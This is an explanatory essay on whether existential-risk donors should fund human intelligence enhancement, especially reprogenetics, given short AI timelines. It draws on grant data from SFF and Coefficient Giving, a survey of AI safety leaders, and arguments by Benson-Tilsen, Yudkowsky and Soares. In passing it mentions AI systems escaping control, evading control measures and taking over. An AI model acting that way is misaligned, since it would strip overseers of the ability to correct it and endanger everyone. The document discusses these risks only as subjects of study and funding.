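# Short AI timelines and the funding of human intelligence enhancement in existential-risk philanthropy

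## What choice do funders of existential-risk work face?

Existential-risk philanthropy funds work to lower the chance of human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial intelligence is now a central concern. One proposal before donors is human intelligence enhancement, which means raising people's cognitive ability by biological or technical means, in the hope that smarter people could solve AI safety problems that no one alive today can solve. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, promotes a form of it called reprogenetics, which uses genetic and reproductive technology to let parents make genomic choices for their future children. In September 2025 he wrote that funders had told him several times that they did not want to pay for reprogenetics because "AGI is coming too soon for that to matter". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI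 that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can.

This account comes from Benson-Tilsen rather than from a named funder. He says his wording is approximate, and he has a stake in the matter, since *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses* on Manifund is a fundraising page for his own project, including his salary. A funder who turns down a controversial proposal may also have reasons that are more awkward to give than a forecast. However, others have made the same objection publicly. A commenter on his Effective Altruism Forum post *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) argued that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, and that AGI might arrive within 15.

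Donors have to divide a limited sum between projects that take very different amounts of time to produce results. A team that tests current AI models for dangerous behaviour can report within a year or two, and a campaign for a new law may succeed or fail within one parliament. Reprogenetics needs years of laboratory work, and then the children have to grow up. If AGI arrives in eight years, only the faster projects will have had time to have any effect. If it arrives in forty, reprogenetics may have produced a generation of unusually able researchers, while much of what the testing team learned about the models of the 2020s will be out of date.

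Benson-Tilsen replies to the funders most fully in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), which he describes as a one-sided collection of arguments. He concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. But he argues that nobody should be very confident AGI will come that soon, and that even people who are should give far more money to enhancement. He also argues that enhancing adults, which seems quicker, would probably take decades too.

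### The terms of the dispute

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad defines existential risks as those "that threaten the survival or development of humanity". In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1 per cent worse if only people alive today are counted, but vastly worse if the count includes everyone who might have lived afterwards. A catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone can also be existential if it leaves humanity permanently in a much worse condition.

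Forecasts of AGI depend on how it is defined. Under most definitions, a system that could found and run a company if given seed capital would qualify, but a chatbot that only drafts the business plan would not. Benson-Tilsen sets the bar higher. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he defines AGI as something that has very large effects on the world in the same sort of way that humanity does. In the *FAQ*, he specifies "fluid" intelligence (roughly, the ability to work out new things rather than reuse stored skill) together with software's advantages in improving itself, and he thinks a system with both would be likely to take over the world soon after its creation. If a funder predicts AGI by 2030 but means a program that can do most office work, that prediction doesn't by itself conflict with his timeline.

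Human intelligence enhancement ranges from modest to very ambitious. Removing lead from paint and petrol is a modest form, since lead lowers children's IQ. A commenter on *New cause area* claimed that one charity does this for less than a dollar per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen replied that such work would deserve high priority if the figure were right, but that his own interest is in having more people of very high ability. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive capability. By his rounding, one person in a billion reaches six standard deviations and one in a trillion reaches seven, so the world's roughly eight billion people probably don't include anyone at seven. Strong enhancement means enhancement on this scale, enough to produce many people at or above the level of today's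 rarest geniuses. Many writers call the whole subject "human intelligence amplification", or HIA. Benson-Tilsen prefers this term because he thinks "enhancement" presumes a settled notion of what is better, a presumption he associates with eugenics.

Reprogenetics already exists in a weak form. A couple who have several embryos after in vitro fertilisation can have a company sequence them and compute a polygenic score for each, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants that each have a small effect. The parents can then choose an embryo with, say, a lower predicted risk of heart disease. The strong enhancement that Benson-Tilsen wants would need techniques that are still in development, and every version involves waiting for the children to grow up.

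### Why a timeline is a distribution

In this field, a person's "timelines" are a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive. They are easy to confuse with a single predicted date, but two people with the same median can differ widely on whether a slow project will finish in time. Suppose two donors both think AGI is as likely as not within 15 years. One puts 95 per cent of the probability within 25 years, while the other puts 65 per cent there and spreads the rest over the following century. For a project that pays off in year 25, the first donor sees a 5 per cent chance that the work is ready before AGI, and the second sees a 35 per cent chance.

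The funders' remark, as Benson-Tilsen reports it, doesn't make clear whether they think AGI will come first or only that it may. A project that needs 25 years is worth nothing as a defence against AI if AGI is certain to come first, but a chance of arriving too late only reduces the project's value in proportion. People with short timelines, which put most of the probability on AGI within about ten years, can hold either view. Benson-Tilsen guessed that the funders, if pressed for a number, might mean a 90 per cent chance of AGI within 20 years, and he objected that a decision ought to change if the number were 40 per cent. His objection is sound arithmetically, because the probability left for a later AGI would then be 60 per cent instead of 10. Whether even 10 per cent justifies a grant depends on the cost of the project and on what else the money could do.

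### How enhancement became an answer to AI risk

The idea predates the present dispute. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, researchers associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published an analysis of how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, treated biological enhancement and machine intelligence as separate routes to intelligence beyond the present human range, and considered how progress on one might affect the dangers of the other.

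Before turning to human intelligence enhancement, Benson-Tilsen worked for seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. In his *Overview* (2024), he wrote that people now alive cannot work out how to make AGI safely in the time available, that the remedy is to create people who can, and that he was convinced this was the only way forward. His premise is disputable, because alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims fit human ones, might be easier than he thinks, or too hard even for the people he hopes to create.

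Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the proposal in 2025, when they published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A page on the book's website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, invites scientists, investors and donors to get in touch. It also gives a second argument for enhancement, that fast progress in science and medicine by human brainpower would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman machines. In November Benson-Tilsen addressed an objection several people had raised with him, that more smart people might mean more people building dangerous AI. His blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) explains why he thinks enhancement helps on balance, and a companion essay of January 2026 describes how it could do harm.

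Then, in *New cause area* (March 2026), he complained that effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, had hardly discussed the subject. A commenter replied with a list of earlier threads under the name "genetic enhancement", many of them bitter. Funding was by then less uniform than the reported remark suggests. *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), which Benson-Tilsen posted at the end of April under his forum name TsviBT, describes a round of grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund for which he was a recommender.

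### Importance, tractability, neglectedness and the deadline

Donors in this field usually compare causes by asking how important, tractable and neglected each problem is. They want to find marginal value, the good done by the next dollar rather than the average one. For example, childhood vaccination is among the most effective health measures known, but governments and large foundations already pay for most of it, so a new donor's dollar may achieve much less than the average dollar has.

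80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the test to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and gives each factor a quantitative definition:

- Importance (there called scale) is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability (solvability) is the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the per cent increase in resources that one extra dollar represents.

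When the three factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar, which *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* expresses as marginal utility per dollar. Neglectedness can dominate the product. An extra $100,000 is a 10 per cent increase for a field that receives $1 million a year but a 0.01 per cent increase for one that receives $1 billion, a thousandfold difference. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, which means that progress grows with the logarithm of total resources R and the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/R.

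Neglectedness is the strongest part of the case for enhancement. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. If ten people worked on enhancement as an answer to AI risk, enhancement would be a hundred times more neglected by headcount on the 80,000 Hours scoring table. Benson-Tilsen makes the same appeal by asking readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to accelerate enhancement, though his numbers are rhetorical.

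There are reasons to discount the advantage of neglectedness. 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only where others stay away for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, an enormous problem that few research institutes work on directly, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. People with other aims may also do much of the useful work. Stem-cell biologists and geneticists, for example, advance reprogenetics while studying infertility and disease. If so, extra money from a donor who cares about AI speeds up progress by less than the small headcount suggests. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight in general.

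None of the three definitions contains a separate term for time. A deadline fits most naturally under tractability, because a solution that arrives after the catastrophe solves nothing. Suppose that doubling the money for enhancement would remove 2 per cent of the risk from AI if the work produced results before AGI, and that a funder gives this a 25 per cent chance. The figure to enter is then 0.5 per cent. The deadline has cut the project's value to a quarter, but a hundredfold advantage in neglectedness would easily outweigh that if everything else were equal. It seldom is, and the 2 per cent is an invented number for which nobody has a good estimate. A funder who rejects enhancement solely because AGI is coming too soon has in effect entered zero. A funder can also make the opposite mistake of treating neglect as evidence of a missed opportunity when other donors have avoided enhancement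 because they correctly judged it too slow. A fuller calculation has to follow the chance of AGI year by year.

The date of a piece of work affects its value in other ways. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that people foresee distant threats poorly, so early work on them often addresses the wrong problem. He thought it plausible that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He also gave several reasons to start early. One was what he called serial depth, meaning that some projects have stages that must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Reprogenetics is an extreme case, since more money may speed up the laboratory work but the children would take just as long to grow up. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others, because the examples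 he knew from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord also cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A child born the year after his essay would be 25 in 2040.

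## Where does the money go now?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises a few donors on which grants to make, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. It publishes most of its recommendations with the amounts, so it is the easiest place to check whether donors who worry about AI also pay for human intelligence enhancement. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, above the $10 million to $20 million that SFF had forecast. The largest recommendation was $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AGI will arrive. The AI Policy Institute came next with $1.64 million, followed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with $1.61 million and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, with $1.5 million.

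One analyst looked briefly at the website of each of the 89 recommended organisations and assigned it one or two causes. His minimum for a cause is the total for organisations he was confident work mainly or wholly on it. His maximum adds the full amount for every other organisation that does some work on it, and his best guess is the average of the two.

| Cause | Best guess | Minimum | Maximum |
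|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2 million | $30.6 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3 million | $2.9 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | $0.03 million | $0.3 million |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | $1.3 million | $2.9 million |

On these figures, AI received about 86 per cent of the money. "Everything else" includes fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics. The analyst had the impression that SFF used to spread its money more widely, giving more to work on nuclear war and general resilience to catastrophe, and that progress in AI had changed this. He had not examined earlier years in the same depth, and some of the change came from older grantees that had moved into AI.

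A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less money, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has grown. The round totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $5.4 million for 2020, $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024. In 2025 causes other than AI received about $4.8 million, nearly as much as SFF distributed to all causes in 2020.

One recommendation on the 2025 list bears directly on reprogenetics. SFF recommended $667,000, about 2 per cent of the total, for Ovelle Bio, a company trying to make human eggs from stem cells. Lab-made eggs could give parents far more embryos to choose from than IVF does now, though they would also help women who can't conceive with their own eggs. The entry lists the purpose only as general support. It also has two asterisks, which mean at least two of SFF's evaluators wished to disown the recommendation publicly.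 Only one other entry has an asterisk, and it has just one. SFF did not publish the evaluators' reasons.

Benson-Tilsen's organisation, the Berkeley Genomics Project, is not on the 2025 list. SFF doesn't name unsuccessful applicants, so the list doesn't show whether the project applied. It has sought donations from the public through Manifund, a website where donors can support individual projects.

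### How the S-Process chooses

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Its evaluators, called Recommenders, read the applications and state how much good the next dollar would do for each one at each level of funding. These marginal utility functions usually slope downwards, because an organisation's first $100,000 tends to matter more than its fifth. The donor then states how much he values giving each Recommender the next dollar. Software combines the two sets of functions, in effect letting each Recommender send money to whichever application they value most at that point. The Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers during the round. In 2025, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts himself.

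The procedure favours projects that one person thinks excellent over projects that everyone thinks fairly good. Suppose two Recommenders can each direct $200,000, and both value a policy group at 6 points a dollar however much it gets. The first values the first $100,000 for an enhancement laboratory at 10 points a dollar and anything beyond that at 2. The second thinks the laboratory is worthless. The first Recommender gives the laboratory $100,000, and the policy group gets the remaining $300,000. If SFF averaged the two opinions instead, the laboratory would score at most 5 points a dollar, less than the policy group's 6, and the policy group would get all $400,000.

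This helps explain how Ovelle could receive a substantial sum over the objections of at least two evaluators. In 2025 twelve Recommenders worked in three tracks. The six-member Main Track supplied $559,000 of Ovelle's money, and the Freedom and Fairness tracks supplied none. The other $108,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's functions. Ovelle therefore ranked above some competing uses even on the average valuation, although a very high number from one enthusiast can raise an average a lot. Nate Soares, who has argued publicly for enhancement, sat on the Main Track, but SFF publishes totals by track and not by person, so the money can't be traced to any individual.

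SFF also reran its software to see where an extra $5 million or $15 million would have gone, and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With the larger sum, METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, would have gained $1.21 million. Ovelle is on neither list, so it would have received little or none of the extra money. SFF left out any amount that was below both $100,000 and a tenth of what the organisation had asked for. Ovelle's supporters may have thought that $667,000 met the company's needs for the time being.

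### The enhancement round of 2026

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave human enhancement its own budget. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* sets aside $14 million to $28 million for the main round and $2 million to $4 million for each of three themes (climate change, animal welfare, and Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment). Enhancement would therefore get roughly a tenth of the $20 million to $40 million total. Each theme has its own Recommenders, who consider only applications to that theme, so an enhancement project in this round competes with other enhancement projects and not with AI safety groups.

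SFF begins its case for the round by noting that people have already enhanced themselves in ordinary ways, with clothing, eyeglasses and antibiotics. It warns that AI could replace the human species entirely if humanity isn't careful. It says enhancement, especially of intelligence, would give humans an "alternative path" to "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically". It adds that the world's demand for intelligence is enormous, since people have used theirs to defeat diseases and will need to keep doing so. SFF also says its theme rounds are meant to reach work that earlier rounds may not have supported.

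Benson-Tilsen wants exceptionally able people because they might solve the alignment problem, whereas SFF describes a population that can keep pace with AI. SFF's goal would take at least as long to reach, because it requires many enhanced people and not just a few brilliant researchers. SFF doesn't say when it expects AGI or how long enhancement would take, so it doesn't address the objection that AGI is coming too soon for enhancement to help.

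The theme is also broader than reprogenetics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sought evaluators with knowledge of stem cells, mRNA treatments, brain-computer interfaces, brain preservation and scanning, and human improvement that uses AI. It invited both laboratory research and philosophical work on how people should use the technologies. Companies and charities could apply, for either a grant or an investment. Perhaps only a fraction of the $2 million to $4 million will go to strong enhancement.

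Benson-Tilsen is one of several Recommenders for the round. Writing as TsviBT, he told applicants that he would favour strong enhancement over small gains in brainpower and that he thought reprogenetics was the method most likely to work. His ideal application would explain a specific technology, give a detailed route to it, identify the main obstacles and propose to remove one. He admitted that hardly anyone could meet that standard. He was also open to work on ethics and regulation and to research on brain interfaces. He was sceptical of brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software, mainly because he thinks it is dangerous. He stressed that he would not have the final say on any grant.

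A reader asked him whether he expected AGI to take a long time or hoped for a pause, meaning an enforced halt or long slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems. He answered "Both", and added that he thought confidence in short timelines was unjustified with or without a pause. He would welcome something faster than reprogenetics but knew of nothing faster that seemed likely to work. So at least one person advising on this money has considered the timing objection and rejected it.

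Applications closed on 8 July 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to announce its recommendations by the end of November and to pay the grants by the end of March 2027. It does not appear to have announced any by early October.

### Coefficient Giving's much larger budget

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gives on a much larger scale. Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, or about $11 million a day. At that rate, SFF's entire enhancement round equals less than half a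 day's giving. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million by late summer 2026.

The increase came faster than Coefficient Giving expected. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not grow dramatically that year. He added that for several years he had half expected AI to slow down, and that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much more accurately. That spring Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for more than ten new grantmakers and senior generalists and forecast about $1 billion in giving for AI safety and biological risk together. By the end of the summer, it expected to give more than that to AI safety alone.

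Some of the money explicitly funds work that prepares for AGI arriving early. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* describes a fund that supports four kinds of work: technical safety research, governance and policy, training and field-building, and new projects that would matter most if timelines are short. "Transformative AI" is the organisation's term for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, a looser standard than most definitions of AGI. In 2025 Claire Zabel, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, started a team, listed in its hiring notice as Short Timelines Special Projects, to work out what to do if such AI arrives within a few years.

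However, Coefficient Giving's other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across timelines. Its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of its current work would be worth doing even if timelines are long. Berger describes the approach as diversified, with a preference for work that looks useful in many futures.

The fund's four kinds of work do not include enhancement. This is weak evidence of Coefficient Giving's opinion of it, because a short public list can't name everything a funder would consider, and the organisation also supports scientific research outside its AI programme. It may have considered enhancement and turned it down, or never received a proposal it thought good enough.

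Coefficient Giving's recent AI grants mostly pay people who are already able to do the work. The largest, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Benson-Tilsen also wants people of very rare ability to work on alignment, but this grant seeks to recruit them from other fields. He thinks the problem needs people more able than anyone now alive, and recruitment can't provide them.

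### What AI safety leaders would fund

Leaders of existential-risk organisations influence donors by advising them and applying to them for grants. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism holds for leaders in the field, surveyed people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The AI must be able to do each job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers have adopted it.

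| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 25 per cent chance of AGI (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
| Year with a 50 per cent chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

Twenty-two per cent of respondents thought AGI had at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and 73 per cent thought the same for 2035. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had excluded physical work. The mean risk estimate was 34 per cent, higher than the median because nine people gave figures of 70 per cent or more. People with shorter timelines tended to give higher risk estimates, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). Some respondents thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction, and one put the risk of extinction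 below 10 per cent.

A child born in 2027 would be six in 2033, the median respondent's year, and only 18 in 2045, the latest year anyone gave. That looks bad for reprogenetics, but the survey asked only about the earlier half of each person's distribution, and a project that takes 30 years depends on the later half.

The organisers then asked whether the community should put more or less into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents most clearly favoured more work against AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship that rests on AI. This averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more of it. "Better futures" work, which tries to make the future good and not just survivable, averaged +0.51. Preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the problem that enhancement's advocates most want to solve, averaged −0.14. Respondents with medians of 2032 or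 earlier leaned towards more resources for it, while those with later medians leaned clearly towards fewer.

This split is a problem for anyone raising money for enhancement. The leaders who most wanted to spend more on misaligned AI expected AGI soonest, so they would also expect the least time for enhanced children to grow up. Leaders who expected AGI later were less inclined to increase that spending.

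Respondents could choose up to three fields that should get significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. Attendees broadly agreed in their memos for the meeting that AI safety was short of talent rather than money.

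The sample limits how far these answers generalise. One critic, commenting on the results, guessed that the circles the organisers invited people from account for about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He added that widely read memos had urged attendees to prioritise AI-enabled takeover, and that the question about resources was ambiguous. Some people may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others may have wanted more resources for every problem. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably formed their views, and perhaps completed the survey, before reading the memos. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The survey is a fair guide to what one influential group believed in early 2026, and that group overlaps with the people who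 advise donors.

### New money from AI companies

Philanthropy for AI safety was small until recently. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that donors gave about 20 times as much to reduce climate risks as to AI safety. Climate donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, which implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Coefficient Giving also said it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. Some were good projects that Good Ventures had chosen not to support, and others were policy groups that needed a wider mix of donors. Coefficient Giving advises outside donors and was seeking more of them, so it had an interest in making these opportunities sound good.

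Far more money may be coming, much of it from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, which owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, announced a first commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Coefficient Giving, in its own account of its expansion, says that both the amount and the timing are unclear.

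If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours supposes, tripling the money in a field cuts the value of the next dollar to a third, unless good opportunities also multiply. Coefficient Giving thinks they have multiplied in AI safety, because more capable models have made useful experiments easier to run. If they stop multiplying as the new money arrives, a neglected field such as enhancement will look better by comparison.

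Funders also need people to spend new money well. Coefficient Giving says that its biggest bottleneck is staff, and its grantmakers handle an average of at least $10 million each per year. A grantmaker with that workload has little reason to spend weeks learning reproductive biology for a $500,000 grant. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to start ambitious new organisations, is specifically for AI safety. SFF's enhancement round partly solves the staffing problem by appointing evaluators who already know the subject.

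### Private investment in embryos and brain interfaces

Commercial investors have put far more into technologies related to enhancement than existential-risk donors have. Nucleus Genomics, which sells polygenic scores for embryos and genetic tests for adults, had raised about $32 million by January 2025, including $14 million announced that month. Later that year Preventive, which is studying whether embryos can be edited safely to prevent disease, announced that it had raised about $30 million. Each company's total is several times the upper limit of SFF's 2026 round.

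Brain interfaces attract much more money. Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced a $650 million funding round in June 2025. In January 2026 Merge Labs, a start-up that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, announced a round of about $250 million, with OpenAI among the investors. The two rounds total about $900 million, the same order of magnitude as Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety spending for 2026.

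Little of this money is for producing geniuses. Neuralink's first patients were people with paralysis, who use its implant to control a computer. Parents who pay for embryo screening mostly want to avoid disease. Investors also need a return within a decade or so, so they have more reason to fund better embryo tests, which a clinic can sell at once, than basic work on egg development or chromosome engineering, which may not yield a product for many years. Benson-Tilsen advises looking for the work that mainstream science and business neglect, and doing that.

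Private capital weakens the claim that enhancement is neglected, because a company may soon pay for what a charity would have funded. But it could also make a well-chosen grant more valuable, since a solution to one missing step could build on hundreds of millions of dollars of work that others have already funded. Philanthropic money can also go to companies. SFF recommended $667,000 from a philanthropist's budget for Ovelle, a company that could raise ordinary investment.

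### Inferring motives from grants

These figures can't confirm that funders turned enhancement down because they expected AGI first, since published grant lists include only funded projects. A missing project may have been rejected as too slow, but it may equally have had a weak team, a poor plan or no legal entity to receive the money, or it may already have had enough support from elsewhere. Its founder may never have applied, or the donor may have wanted to avoid the controversy over genetic selection. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets.

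Even when a grant is made, it is hard to tell why. A Recommender who backed Ovelle could have been thinking of infertile couples, future alignment researchers, or both. Those who disowned the recommendation might have objected to the science, the ethics, the use of charitable money for a company, or the likely delay before the work had any effect. The S-Process also combines several people's judgements, which makes it harder still to attribute the result to one motive.

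SFF's other choices suggest that it does not treat all slow work as worthless. In the same round it recommended $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which campaigns for longer human lives, and $85,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. Neither obviously depends on when AGI arrives. In 2026 it opened a round for a technology whose best-known advocate concedes that it would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years. Tallinn and his advisers may believe that AGI will probably come sooner and still think it worth spending a tenth of the budget in case it doesn't.

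## Would more intelligent people make AI less dangerous?

Even if AGI comes late enough for enhanced children to grow up first, a donor still needs a reason to think they would make it safer. Benson-Tilsen gives his reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) collects every reason he could think of for the opposite conclusion. He thinks many of these objections are wrong or misleading as stated, but some of them worry him.

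In both essays he assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless someone has solved alignment. In part 2 he considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points (about two to three standard deviations), enough to turn an average person into a genius. He also assumes that anyone may use the technology, because he thinks it would be wrong, and probably impossible, to reserve it for people of good character. This assumption makes his case harder to defend, since some users will want to build AGI.

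### Problems that allow only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares give the central argument for enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that people are so far from solving it that a researcher's confidence in a solution is poor evidence that it works. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who regularly thought they knew how to turn lead into gold, even though knowing ought to feel different from merely seeming to know. Most sciences survive such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them, but a mistake about a superintelligent machine might leave nobody alive to correct it.

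Many AI researchers hope that AI will solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no way to check its answer. They would rather have smarter humans work on it. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed its effects. They hope that people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would no longer expect unworkable ideas to succeed.

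Einstein's career supports only part of this hope. He found a correct theory with little evidence, but he spent most of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that failed. Despite his ability, he couldn't tell which project would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people more able than Einstein, but in that case they are counting on a degree of self-knowledge that nobody has yet observed.

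Benson-Tilsen argues more generally that building a beneficial AI takes far more understanding than building a destructive one, just as surgery takes more understanding than cutting someone open. People who only want a powerful AI can keep trying until something works, but those who want a safe one may get only one attempt, so they have to rely on theory and foresight. He concludes that extra brainpower should help safety more than it helps AI development in general.

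This conclusion is weaker if dangerous behaviour appears first in systems too limited to do lasting harm, because researchers could then study the failures, correct them and try again many times. The value of enhancement therefore depends partly on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to much stronger ones, and people in the field disagree about that.

Benson-Tilsen also applies the "reversal test", from Bostrom's work on enhancement. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce existential risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so an increase should probably help. In part 2 he offers the counterargument that laws and institutions have adapted to the people who exist now, and that a rapid change in human ability could disrupt them. If so, the present level might be safer than a sudden change, even if it isn't ideal.

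### Would they refuse to build it?

Even most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, and Benson-Tilsen thinks more intelligent people would see the danger for themselves. He expects very intelligent researchers to readily grasp that a self-improving AI could escape control, just as someone with a good feel for exponential growth is frightened by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He accepts that clever people can deceive themselves, but he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. AI researchers would also face social pressure. They can now dismiss critics as less intelligent or less well informed, but that would be difficult if large numbers of obviously more intelligent people, who understood AI better, said that nobody should build AGI.

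A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* offered some evidence that more intelligent people would not make AI less dangerous. The commenter calculated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and said that almost none of them are trying to do anything about AI risk. The commenter inferred that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see what matters most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement might create more and harder strategic problems without making humanity any better at strategy. The figure of 11 million depends on a worldwide average IQ of 100. It falls to about one million if the average is 90, which another commenter suggested as a rough alternative. Either number is far larger than the thousand or so people who work on alignment and control, by 80,000 Hours' estimate.

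Benson-Tilsen's provisional answer is that strategic competence, like philosophical insight, deep empathy and skill at organising people, needs high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. He thinks more intelligence would greatly help people who already have those traits but would be a poor substitute for them in everyone else. He therefore wants to cultivate the other traits as well, for example through good parenting.

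The commenter's observation is less damaging than it looks, because most people at every level of ability ignore AI risk. The useful comparison is between the share of very able people who work on it and the share of everyone else who does, and nobody in the exchange had those figures. Many gifted people also choose a career before they hear about AI risk, and few AI safety employers have tried to recruit them. Coefficient Giving's grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute may show whether leading mathematicians stayed away because they thought the problem unimportant or because nobody had asked them. But ability alone clearly doesn't make people act on the danger, since many of the people building the most advanced AI are very able and have heard the warnings.

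Research on ordinary differences in intelligence has had mixed results. Keith Stanovich and other psychologists have found that people with high test scores are almost as prone as others to favour evidence for what they already believe, although they avoid some other errors of reasoning. Economists have found that groups with higher scores on reasoning tests cooperate more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which a player gains by cheating once but everyone loses if cheating becomes normal. Most of the players were students, and the games had fixed rules and small stakes. Nobody has tested people at the level that strong enhancement aims for. Better cooperation also wouldn't necessarily make AI less dangerous, since people could cooperate inside a company that is building AGI.

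### The motive for building AGI

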